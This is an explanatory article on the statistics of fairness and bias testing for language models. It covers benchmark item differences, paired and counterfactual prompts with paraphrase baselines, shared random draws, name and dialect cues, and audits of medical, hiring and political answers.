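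| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random tests reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the full test predicted which of two near-tied models would lead on the low-DIF items barely better than chance. But the overall rankings barely changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places, because most models' scores are further apart.

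WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, showed no such effect. It is the smallest of the five benchmarks, with 1,267 items, and even random halves of it reversed a third of the near ties. Its items showed DIF between families, and when the models were split in half, the pattern was similar in both halves. So DIF can be repeatable without affecting close rankings more than random sampling of items does.

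Differences between families don't explain all of the effect in the other benchmarks, because near-tied models from the same family also switched places about 10 percentage points more often than on random items. The size of the effect also depends on the method used to estimate ability. With a different method, the excess over random items fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BBH.

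The low-DIF items do not necessarily give the more accurate ranking either. One model family may really be better at chemistry, and removing the items that show this would make the test worse for chemists. No family gained from the low-DIF items on every benchmark, and the questions' topics did not explain the DIF. A buyer choosing between two nearly tied models should therefore test them on the buyer's own tasks instead of relying on either ranking.

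### When the correct answer is "Yes"

Two models with the same score can succeed on very different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied this in November 2026 with results for 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. They extended item response theory by placing models and items on a map:

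log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability + item's easiness − distance between model and item

A model is more likely to solve items near it than equally easy items further away. The computer calculates all the positions to fit the results, without using the content of the items.

On this map, items from the same task often clustered by their correct answer. In the task Web of Lies, which asks whether a person is telling the truth, the model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite, so both scored about 50%. The data don't include the models' answers, but we would see this pattern if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

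A model's tendency to favor one answer can create a false gap between subgroups. If the correct answer is "Yes" for 70% of the history questions and 30% of the law questions, a model that always answers "Yes" scores 70% in history and 30% in law, whatever its ability in either subject. An evaluator comparing yes-or-no questions on two topics should therefore match them on the correct answer as well as on difficulty.

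Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each model's score came from doing better on items with some correct answers than on items with others. Their main example compares a version of Phi-3-mini, which solved 3,253 items, with a version of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 3,239. The totals differ by only 14, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other wrong. Removing the answer effects moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

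These new ranks depend on how the method weights answers, so they are not the models' "true" positions. The method sets each model's answer effects to average zero over 41 possible answers, counting each answer equally. Seventeen of these answers are numbers that occur only in a single counting task. They make up 41% of the answers but only 4% of the items, and DeepSeek was much better at this task than Phi (61% against 39%). If the effects averaged zero over the items instead, leaving the effects out would not change any model's rank. The large shift in ranks is therefore largely due to a change in the mix of answers on which the models are compared.

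The adjustment also failed a check on a smaller set of 17 models. Luo and colleagues scored these models in two ways, by the letter of the chosen option and by the option's text. If a preference for certain letters distorts the letter-based ranking, adjusting for it should bring that ranking closer to the text-based one. Instead, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The map is therefore better for finding patterns to investigate than for correcting a leaderboard.

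### When there is almost nothing to match

Matching requires overlap between the subgroups' items, but a matched result can look precise even when they hardly overlap. Suppose a company compares its medical chatbot's accuracy for doctors and for the general public, using 1,000 questions from each. Doctors mostly ask about drug interactions and test results, while the public mostly asks about symptoms. If only 15 of the public's questions resemble a doctor's question, the evaluator has only 15 pairs. The people who asked those 15 questions may well be nurses or medical students, so the evaluator learns little about either doctors or the public.

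Loosening the definition of "similar" produces more pairs but worse ones. Zheng and Yang faced this tradeoff when they tried to rule out the possibility that their low-DIF items simply tested different abilities. They looked for substitutes among the other items of the same subject and difficulty level that, according to their statistical model, drew on similar abilities. When they allowed differences of up to half a logit, they could replace 31% of the low-DIF items by weight on WinoGrande and 13% on HellaSwag, but at most 0.2% on the other three benchmarks, with only one pair on MMLU.

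With so few substitutes, the comparison test for MMLU was almost identical to the low-DIF test, so both reversed the same near ties. Someone who saw only the difference of zero might wrongly conclude that abilities explained the whole effect. Without the limit, Zheng and Yang could form many more pairs, but the predicted chances of a correct answer typically differed by 26 to 28 percentage points between the items in a pair on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH.

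Along with the matched scores, an evaluator should report how many cases had a match and how similar the cases in each pair are. If there are too few good pairs, the evaluator should collect more cases that match the unpaired ones. For speech recognition, Koenecke and colleagues recommend comparing Black and white speakers from the same region.

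## What does changing one detail of a prompt show?

An evaluator who can't find enough matching cases can write them. To test whether a medical chatbot treats men and women alike, for example, the evaluator can turn every case into a matched pair:

1. Take a prompt, such as a description of a man with chest pain that asks whether he should see a doctor today.
2. Copy it and change one detail. Here "man" becomes "woman" and "he" becomes "she".
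3. Give both versions to the model in separate conversations, several times each if its answers vary.
4. Compare the answers within each pair, then average over many pairs.

The edited copy is a counterfactual prompt. If x is the original and x′ is the copy, the estimand is E[Y(x′) − Y(x)], where Y could be 1 for a "yes" answer and 0 for a "no".

This design removes differences in case mix, because both versions describe the same symptoms. But the edit changes the wording as well as the patient's sex, and language models sometimes change their answers when someone merely rewords a question.

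### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call changing one detail of a prompt a compound treatment, because the edit changes both the detail of interest and the words that express it. To change a patient's gender, an evaluator could turn "28M" into "28F", swap the pronouns, or add a sentence stating that the patient is a woman. Speaking of "the effect of gender" assumes that all these versions have the same effect, which is known as treatment variation irrelevance. If they don't, the effect depends on which version the evaluator chose.

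Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that should preserve the meaning. They measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit changed, then ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all miss that range, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target share.

The matching matters because bigger rewordings change more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%.

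The study uses several measures of change:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of prompts on which the answer changes |
| Mutual information and φ | How closely answers to the two versions agree across all prompts |
| KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the answer probabilities move on each prompt |
| Regression coefficient | Average change in log-odds, including its direction |

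The divergences register changes that don't flip an answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Flip rate, mutual information and φ each give only one number for a whole dataset, so for these metrics they resample the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's edit and paraphrase together, and count how often the edit's extra effect disappears.

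### What happened to earlier findings of bias

On 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. Yang and colleagues had removed questions where gender was clinically relevant, so without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% might have looked like evidence of bias. The difference was also small in a larger model with 70 billion parameters, but there it was statistically significant at the 5% level. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of that model's answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%.

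They also reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that gender and writing style influence models more than human experts. Two Llama models answered three questions about each patient: whether to manage at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to receive resources such as lab tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language, or added colorful language such as exclamations. Applying five measures to each combination of model, question, and edit gave 120 tests. Five were significant after a correction for multiple testing, all of them for the smaller model with colorful language.

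Those 120 tests provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would, because the five measures describe the same answers. There are only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and the five significant results come from two of them. Colorful language was also hard to match with paraphrases that changed as many tokens. It often required changing more than half of the tokens, and some paraphrases changed far fewer, which could exaggerate its effect.

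Comparing the edits with chance variation alone gave many more positive results than comparing them with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to every prompt, and in 14 of the 24 combinations the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original prompt did. Twelve of these 14 were not significant when the edit was compared with paraphrases. The two analyses use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference in results.

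On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people, Yang and colleagues made 14 different changes to the gender, race or age of a white 60-year-old man. None had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, although some moved the answers a lot. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the person's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%.

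The method did find gender bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender in a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the reverse change raised them by about as much. The effect was extremely consistent across 4,472 biographies but rarely changed an answer. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but the models were usually far more certain. At log-odds of 15, the probability stays above 99.999% after the same drop. For the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

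### Can the method detect an effect?

To check that their test wasn't too strict, Yang and colleagues included a positive control, an edit they knew should matter. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, and all five measures were significant for both models.

The negative control made the patient one year older and kept the question the same. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model. The fifth, KL divergence, had a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One borderline result among five measures is not a major concern.

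These controls show that the method can distinguish a huge effect from almost none, but not whether it would detect a modest bias with 100 patients. Suppose paraphrases flip 10% of answers and gender swaps flip 15%. If the two kinds of flip are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points. With the study's correction for multiple testing, an observed difference would need to be about 12 points to be significant. A test of flip rates would therefore detect the true 5-point difference only about 6% of the time.

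In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the divergences detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. Mutual information and φ couldn't detect any effect on the question about resources because the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients.

Even on MedQA's 919 questions, the smaller model's result does not rule out an effect. Its p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with gender swaps flipping answers anywhere from about 2 points less often than paraphrases to 3 points more often. Yang and colleagues caution that their null results mean an effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it is absent.

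### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Paraphrases can also change a prompt's meaning, which makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect. In one MedPerturb case, a patient has a "somewhat intense" ache after sneezing. The paraphrase used to match a one-token gender swap changed this to "fairly intense", which arguably sounds worse. A longer paraphrase changed the question from whether to worry to whether the patient should "consider this urgent". Either change could reasonably affect a model's advice.

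Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Gender edits didn't have a significantly larger effect than this addition either. But the added sentence implies that the patient already has an appointment, which may be relevant to whether they should visit a clinic.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by having people check the paraphrases without seeing the model's answers. Using several paraphrases per prompt would also show how much the baseline depends on their wording.

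### Flips in both directions

A bigger limitation is that most of these measures ignore direction. Suppose a model decides whether to refer 1,000 patients to a specialist:

| Change to the prompt | Yes to no | No to yes | Flip rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 points |
| Man to woman | 90 | 50 | 14% | −4 points |

The flip rates are identical, so a comparison of flip rates would find nothing. But 40 fewer patients get a referral when the prompts describe them as women. The signed average within pairs,

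(50 − 90) / 1,000 = −4 percentage points,

shows this because flips in opposite directions cancel. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 patients and the same percentages, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the same bias could easily be chance.

Suppose that changing a person's race raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the others. The changes are about equally large, but only the change of race has a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues used only unsigned tests, which ignore direction, on DiscrimEval, so their result of 0 out of 14 doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

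A signed average requires an outcome with a direction. The options in a MedQA question have no direction, but an evaluator could still check whether swapping gender makes correct answers less common. A signed average can also hide bias if a model favors women in some tasks and men in others, so it's best to report both signed and unsigned measures, with separate results for each task.

Signed results can depend on the baseline too. In Bias-in-Bios, half of the swaps changed men to women and half did the reverse, so if paraphrases tend to shift every answer toward "professor", the shift cancels out. But Yang and colleagues also tested pain treatment decisions, where every swap changed a white patient to a Black or Asian one. For GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, changing white patients to Asian ones lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 relative to prompts with an extra sentence, but by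 only 0.004 relative to paraphrases. The prompts about Asian patients were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the baselines. Comparing the edited prompts with the unedited originals avoids this problem.

Even an effect with a consistent sign is an effect of the whole edit. If "woman" always replaces "man", any effect of the word itself has the same direction in every pair, so consistency alone can't separate it from an effect of gender. Varying the wording of the edit helps, but whether a given wording can represent a social group is a separate question.

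### Rewriting twice

Swapping a pronoun is easy, but making an answer more helpful or a review more positive requires a full rewrite, and a language model that rewrites a text often changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to cancel many of these unwanted changes when studying reward models, which score the quality of answers and are often used to train language models.

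Suppose we want to know whether a reward model prefers positive movie reviews. We start with a positive review and ask a language model to make it negative, but it also corrects the spelling. Comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of spelling. RATE rewrites the negative version back to positive and compares the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling:

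effect = score(rewritten back to positive) − score(rewritten to negative)

If the original is negative, the procedure runs in the opposite direction.

To test this, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of starting a review with a vowel, because they knew it shouldn't affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an apparent effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

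Across the full dataset, the estimates from single rewrites became less accurate as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero. Using RATE, they also measured a much smaller preference for long answers in several leading reward models than they did by simply comparing long and short answers. They suggest that the "length bias" others had reported may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

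RATE assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. The method would fail if the rewriter made positive reviews more polite than negative ones, because politeness would then differ between the two rewrites. RATE also can't show whether the rewriter changed the intended feature properly. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to judge this subjectively by reading the rewrites.

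### Sharing the random draws

Some differences within a pair come only from chance, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Coupled generation reduces this noise by using the same random draws for both versions. One way to pick a token is

token = the t with the largest value of log p_t + u_t

where p_t is the probability of token t, and u_t is a random number from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. In coupled generation, the two runs have different probabilities but the same random numbers.

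Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 60% to the original prompt and 55% to the edited one. With separate draws, 27% of pairs go from yes to no and 22% go from no to yes. With shared draws, 5% go from yes to no and none go the other way. The average effect is −5 points either way, but results vary much less with shared draws, so the evaluator needs only about a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. For one-word answers, it is even better to read the probabilities directly if the provider reveals them.

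*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared draws to compare different models on the same prompts. Comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions this way took 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method requires the models to use the same set of tokens.

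Shared draws changed a ranking based on a judge's choice of the better of two answers. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first with a compressed version of itself when the draws were separate, but came first alone when they were shared. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage may come from randomness in generation. The ranking may also have changed because their win rate gives no credit for ties, which were more common with shared draws. In their worked example with three models, ranking by wins minus losses gives the same order with shared and separate draws.

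Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used shared draws to study changes in a single detail. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the original draws. They saved the state of the random number generator at every token because the model resumed in the middle of a text, where restarting from the same random seed would have matched the draws to the wrong tokens.

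Changing an invented man to a woman usually lowered his income or left it the same, and changing an invented woman to a man usually raised hers or left it the same. But the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would have missed the effect.

Shared draws make the two answers more alike by design. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that inferring the draws from an observed token always raises that token's probability in the counterfactual text. Sharing fresh draws doesn't bias the average effect, because each answer on its own is as likely as it would be with separate draws. But sharing lowers the flip rate, so flip rates from shared and separate draws aren't comparable. Shared draws also don't solve the wording problem, which still requires a comparison such as a paraphrase.

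### Swapping names in a search system

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find a suitable comparison edit. Kong tested a version of ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well documents match a search query, by changing only the name in professional profiles. Combining 120 pairs of names with 33 professions and 14 profile templates gave 55,440 swaps, which are far from independent because they reuse the same 60 names.

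ColBERTv2 finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the match scores. The difference between two profiles' scores is therefore the sum of the differences for each token, which can be positive or negative. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", the same profile scored 0.250 lower with the name Neha than with the name Jasmine. With Neha, it scored 0.011 higher on the token "doctor" but 0.030 lower on "who".

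Ignoring direction, grammatical tokens such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as "experienced" and the profession. This could look like a hidden sign of name bias, so Kong ran a smaller test with other kinds of edits:

| Edit | Change in grammatical tokens relative to content tokens | Average size of score change |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.39 | 11.4% |
| Numerals | 1.40 or 1.61, depending on the templates | 1.5% |
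| Invented strings | 1.59 | 13.7% |

The ratio is about as high for numerals and invented strings as for names, so a high ratio isn't specific to a person's identity. Names did move scores far more than numerals, but slightly less than invented strings.

None of this rules out name bias. Changing a number differs from changing a name because the edits are in different places and involve different kinds of words. An invented string can also change whether the profile contains a recognizable name. Kong had only five swap pairs for each kind of edit, too few for a precise comparison. The table also shows only the size of the changes, not whether the system consistently ranks one group's names lower.

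### Anthropic's paired political prompts

AI companies use paired prompts in their own evaluations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two prompts in a pair take opposing political perspectives. For example, one asks for help with the Democratic position on healthcare and the other with the Republican position. The nine task types include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence.

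Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers mainly on even-handedness, which means that both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
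| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The table therefore compares models together with their settings.

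A Claude model could be biased when grading Claude, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

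The design differs from a gender swap because the edit changes the task itself. The evidence may be stronger for one side of a topic, in which case equally strong answers would be inaccurate. The score is also unsigned, so a model that always gives conservatives worse help could get the same score as one that gives each side worse help equally often. An evaluator looking for political bias should therefore also report which side got the better answer.

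The evaluation has no equivalent of the paraphrase baseline either. Two answers to the same request can differ in depth by chance, and grading such pairs would show how close to 100% a perfectly neutral model could get. Without that figure, we can't tell whether bias or noise explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3-point shortfall and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 6-point shortfall.

Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledge opposing views. The highest rate was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 does this substantially more often than Opus 4.7. The rate would also rise if a model added caveats only to one side's essays, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean greater balance.

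## Can a name or a dialect stand for a social group?

Evaluators can state a person's group directly in a prompt, by writing "woman" instead of "man", but they often use an indirect cue such as a name. This method comes from studies of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés a typically white name, such as Emily Walsh, and half a typically Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did.

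Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. The names caused it, but the experiment alone doesn't show what employers inferred from them.

### What else a name suggests

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other in Massachusetts birth records, then checked that people in Chicago associated them with the intended race. But the names also differed by class. Among girls with the study's names, 92% of white girls and 61% of Black girls had a mother who had finished high school. Among all girls born in the state, the figures were 84% and 70%, so choosing these names roughly doubled the class difference between the groups.

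If employers were reacting to class, names typical of people with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and sex. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but each group had at most nine names and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that class also affects how clearly a name signals race. Gaddis asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. Respondents recognized Black names as Black 92% of the time when the name was typical of less educated mothers, but only 60% of the time when it was typical of the most educated ones. DaQuan and Jabari show how names can differ by class but not by race. In New York, about 92% of boys with each name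 had Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. If an employer called Jabari more often than DaQuan, the reason could be that Jabari suggests a higher class or that it signals race less clearly.

Names can also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) showed that the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a particular race depends on who lives in the area.

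Most Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black first name. In Gaddis's New York records, only 19% of Black children had a name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did. Résumé audits that use such names therefore don't measure how employers treat the average Black applicant, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge.

### Four ways to signal race to a model

Chatbot users can reveal their race in other ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million prompts. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

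| Cue | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Name | Added a note with the user's first name, such as Tyrone |
| Explicit label | Added a note that the user is, for example, a Black man |
| Conversation | Added an earlier chatbot conversation with a member of the group |
| Dialect | Reworded the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) |

The researchers used three lists of names and two collections of conversations. For every question, they calculated how much a cue changed the average answer compared with no cue. They then checked whether two cues changed the answers to the same questions in the same way.

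| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |
| Different cues for the same group | 0.66 |

The last two rows show that the kind of cue mattered more than the race it signaled.

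The near-perfect agreement between name lists doesn't prove that names signal race reliably, because Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other. Most of what the lists have in common therefore isn't about race. Adding any note with a name may change a model's answers. Suppose a model recommends a doctor 40% of the time without a note, 50% with a note that has a Black name and 51% with one that has a white name. Either note raises the rate by about 10 points, but the racial gap is only 1 point.

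Noise may explain part of dialect's low correlation, because each question has only one dialect rewording, while the results for Black names are averaged over 100 names per list.

### When the direction of bias changes

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, for every cue in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least one cue gave Black users the higher average and another gave white users the higher average, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine.

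A single cue contradicted the direction that most cues pointed in 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Dialect went against the majority in six of the nine combinations, while names rarely did. The majority isn't necessarily right, however, since it could consist of cues that barely affect the models.

Some of these reversals are smaller than they sound. Each name list produced about a million prompts per task, so even a tiny gap could be statistically reliable, and the ratios for names and conversations were mostly close to 1. An evaluator should therefore look at the size of each gap as well as its direction.

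One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a cue with a group. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 recognized over 99% of users with an explicit Black label. With names, the rate was 5% to 11% for Llama and 9% to 36% for GPT-5.2, depending on the list. With conversations, it was below 2% for all three models. So a model may show no name bias only because it didn't associate the names with race. However, a model's stated guess may not reveal everything that influences its answer.

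Wording also matters. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, AAVE lowered the prompts' reading level and conversations raised it. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its outcomes more than any other model's, by 4% to 8% depending on the task. So dialect can affect an answer even when the model shows no sign of inferring the user's race.

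The dialect comparison used AAVE and standard English, with no nonstandard white dialect as a counterpart, so the gap includes any effect of nonstandard wording in general. This makes the cause of the gap less clear, but AAVE speakers who get worse advice are worse off whatever the cause.

GPT-5.2's salary figures differed by about $1,240 between users it inferred were Black and users it inferred were white. The difference between users with Black cues and users with white cues was only about $240 and was not statistically significant. This suggests that the model's inference matters more than the intended signal. But those inferences were not randomized, and whatever led the model to infer that a user was Black could also have affected its advice directly.

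### Pain treatment and the case of Greg Baker

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited 24 configurations of 17 models in November 2026. The same model with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for example, counted as two configurations. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids in six cases written by the researchers and 50 from Q-Pain, a collection written by a clinician.

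Each patient appeared as both a man and a woman of each of four races (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The prompt either stated the race and sex or signaled them with a name, but the Q-Pain cases always kept the pronouns. Young and Matthews compared each version of the patient with the white man in the same case, using the same random seed when the provider allowed it.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A copied rating can't show whether a model is biased, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior.

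None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The study could have been too small to detect differences, so Young and Matthews also used equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible range of a difference lies entirely within a margin considered unimportant. All 574 differences in pain ratings passed with a margin of one point on the 10-point scale, and the largest difference on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points.

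The opioid results were less precise. On Q-Pain, 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid passed with a margin of 10 percentage points. The researchers' own six cases couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

With a less strict correction within each model, six differences remained significant. All six favored Black patients over white men and occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but they didn't test this.

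The audit used two names per group in the researchers' own cases. Gemma 3 12B gave patients called Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names. Todd Walsh, the other white man's name, got 7.77, and the remaining names got between 7.73 and 7.83. In the paired comparisons, the other seven groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, Gemma would have seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than white men's. The low rating could also be chance, since each name had only 30 responses.

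Dose recommendations varied much more between models than between patient identities. On the Q-Pain cases with stated identities, models recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% to 93% of their answers, depending on the model.

### Does a model act on what it associates with a name?

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this in August 2026 with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the upper class. Eight models divided 100 probability points among levels of university prestige and types of school for people with each surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status than it gave common surnames. The smallest difference was 6 points, for GPT-5.4 Nano.

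Elite surnames are also rarer, so the study included ten rare surnames without a known elite association. All eight models still gave the elite surnames more high-status points, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

The models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Changing only the surname had little effect. Gemini's average scores for elite and common surnames differed by 0.01 points, despite its strong association. The effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation for five models. For the other three, the results were too imprecise or too close to that limit to tell whether it was.

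Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. There was also hardly any effect on decisions for the association to predict. Gemini's result is better evidence that a strong association need not change a decision.

The main decision task gave models explicit weights for combining the applicants' qualifications, which left little room for stereotypes. Elite surnames had no significant advantage with or without those weights, but real applications are messier than these profiles. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when a surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing elite surnames only with anonymous profiles would therefore have suggested a bias against the upper class.

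### Can race be a cause?

Each of these experiments changes a cue, but the conclusions are often about race. Some researchers doubt that race can have a causal effect in the usual sense, because nobody can assign it to a person the way a doctor assigns a drug.

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the effect of perceived race rather than race itself. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race without changing the applicant. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision maker first perceives the trait.

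The timing of the treatment determines what an analyst may hold fixed. If the treatment is being born Black, a person's education comes afterwards and may be a mediator, so comparing only people with equal education could remove part of the effect. If the treatment is an employer's perception of the applicant's race when reading a résumé, the applicant's education came earlier, so the analyst can hold it fixed.

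*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, which could include skin color, dialect, neighborhood and social status. Researchers can then study the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as in a résumé audit, or the effect of one element within a group, for instance by comparing Black speakers who use AAVE with Black speakers who don't, as in the earlier analysis of speech recordings.

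Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of a "treatment effect of race". She criticizes the test, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes from an American court, of whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. She argues that social practices and meanings make racial categories what they are, so race is not a separate property that we could change while leaving the rest of a person's social position the same.

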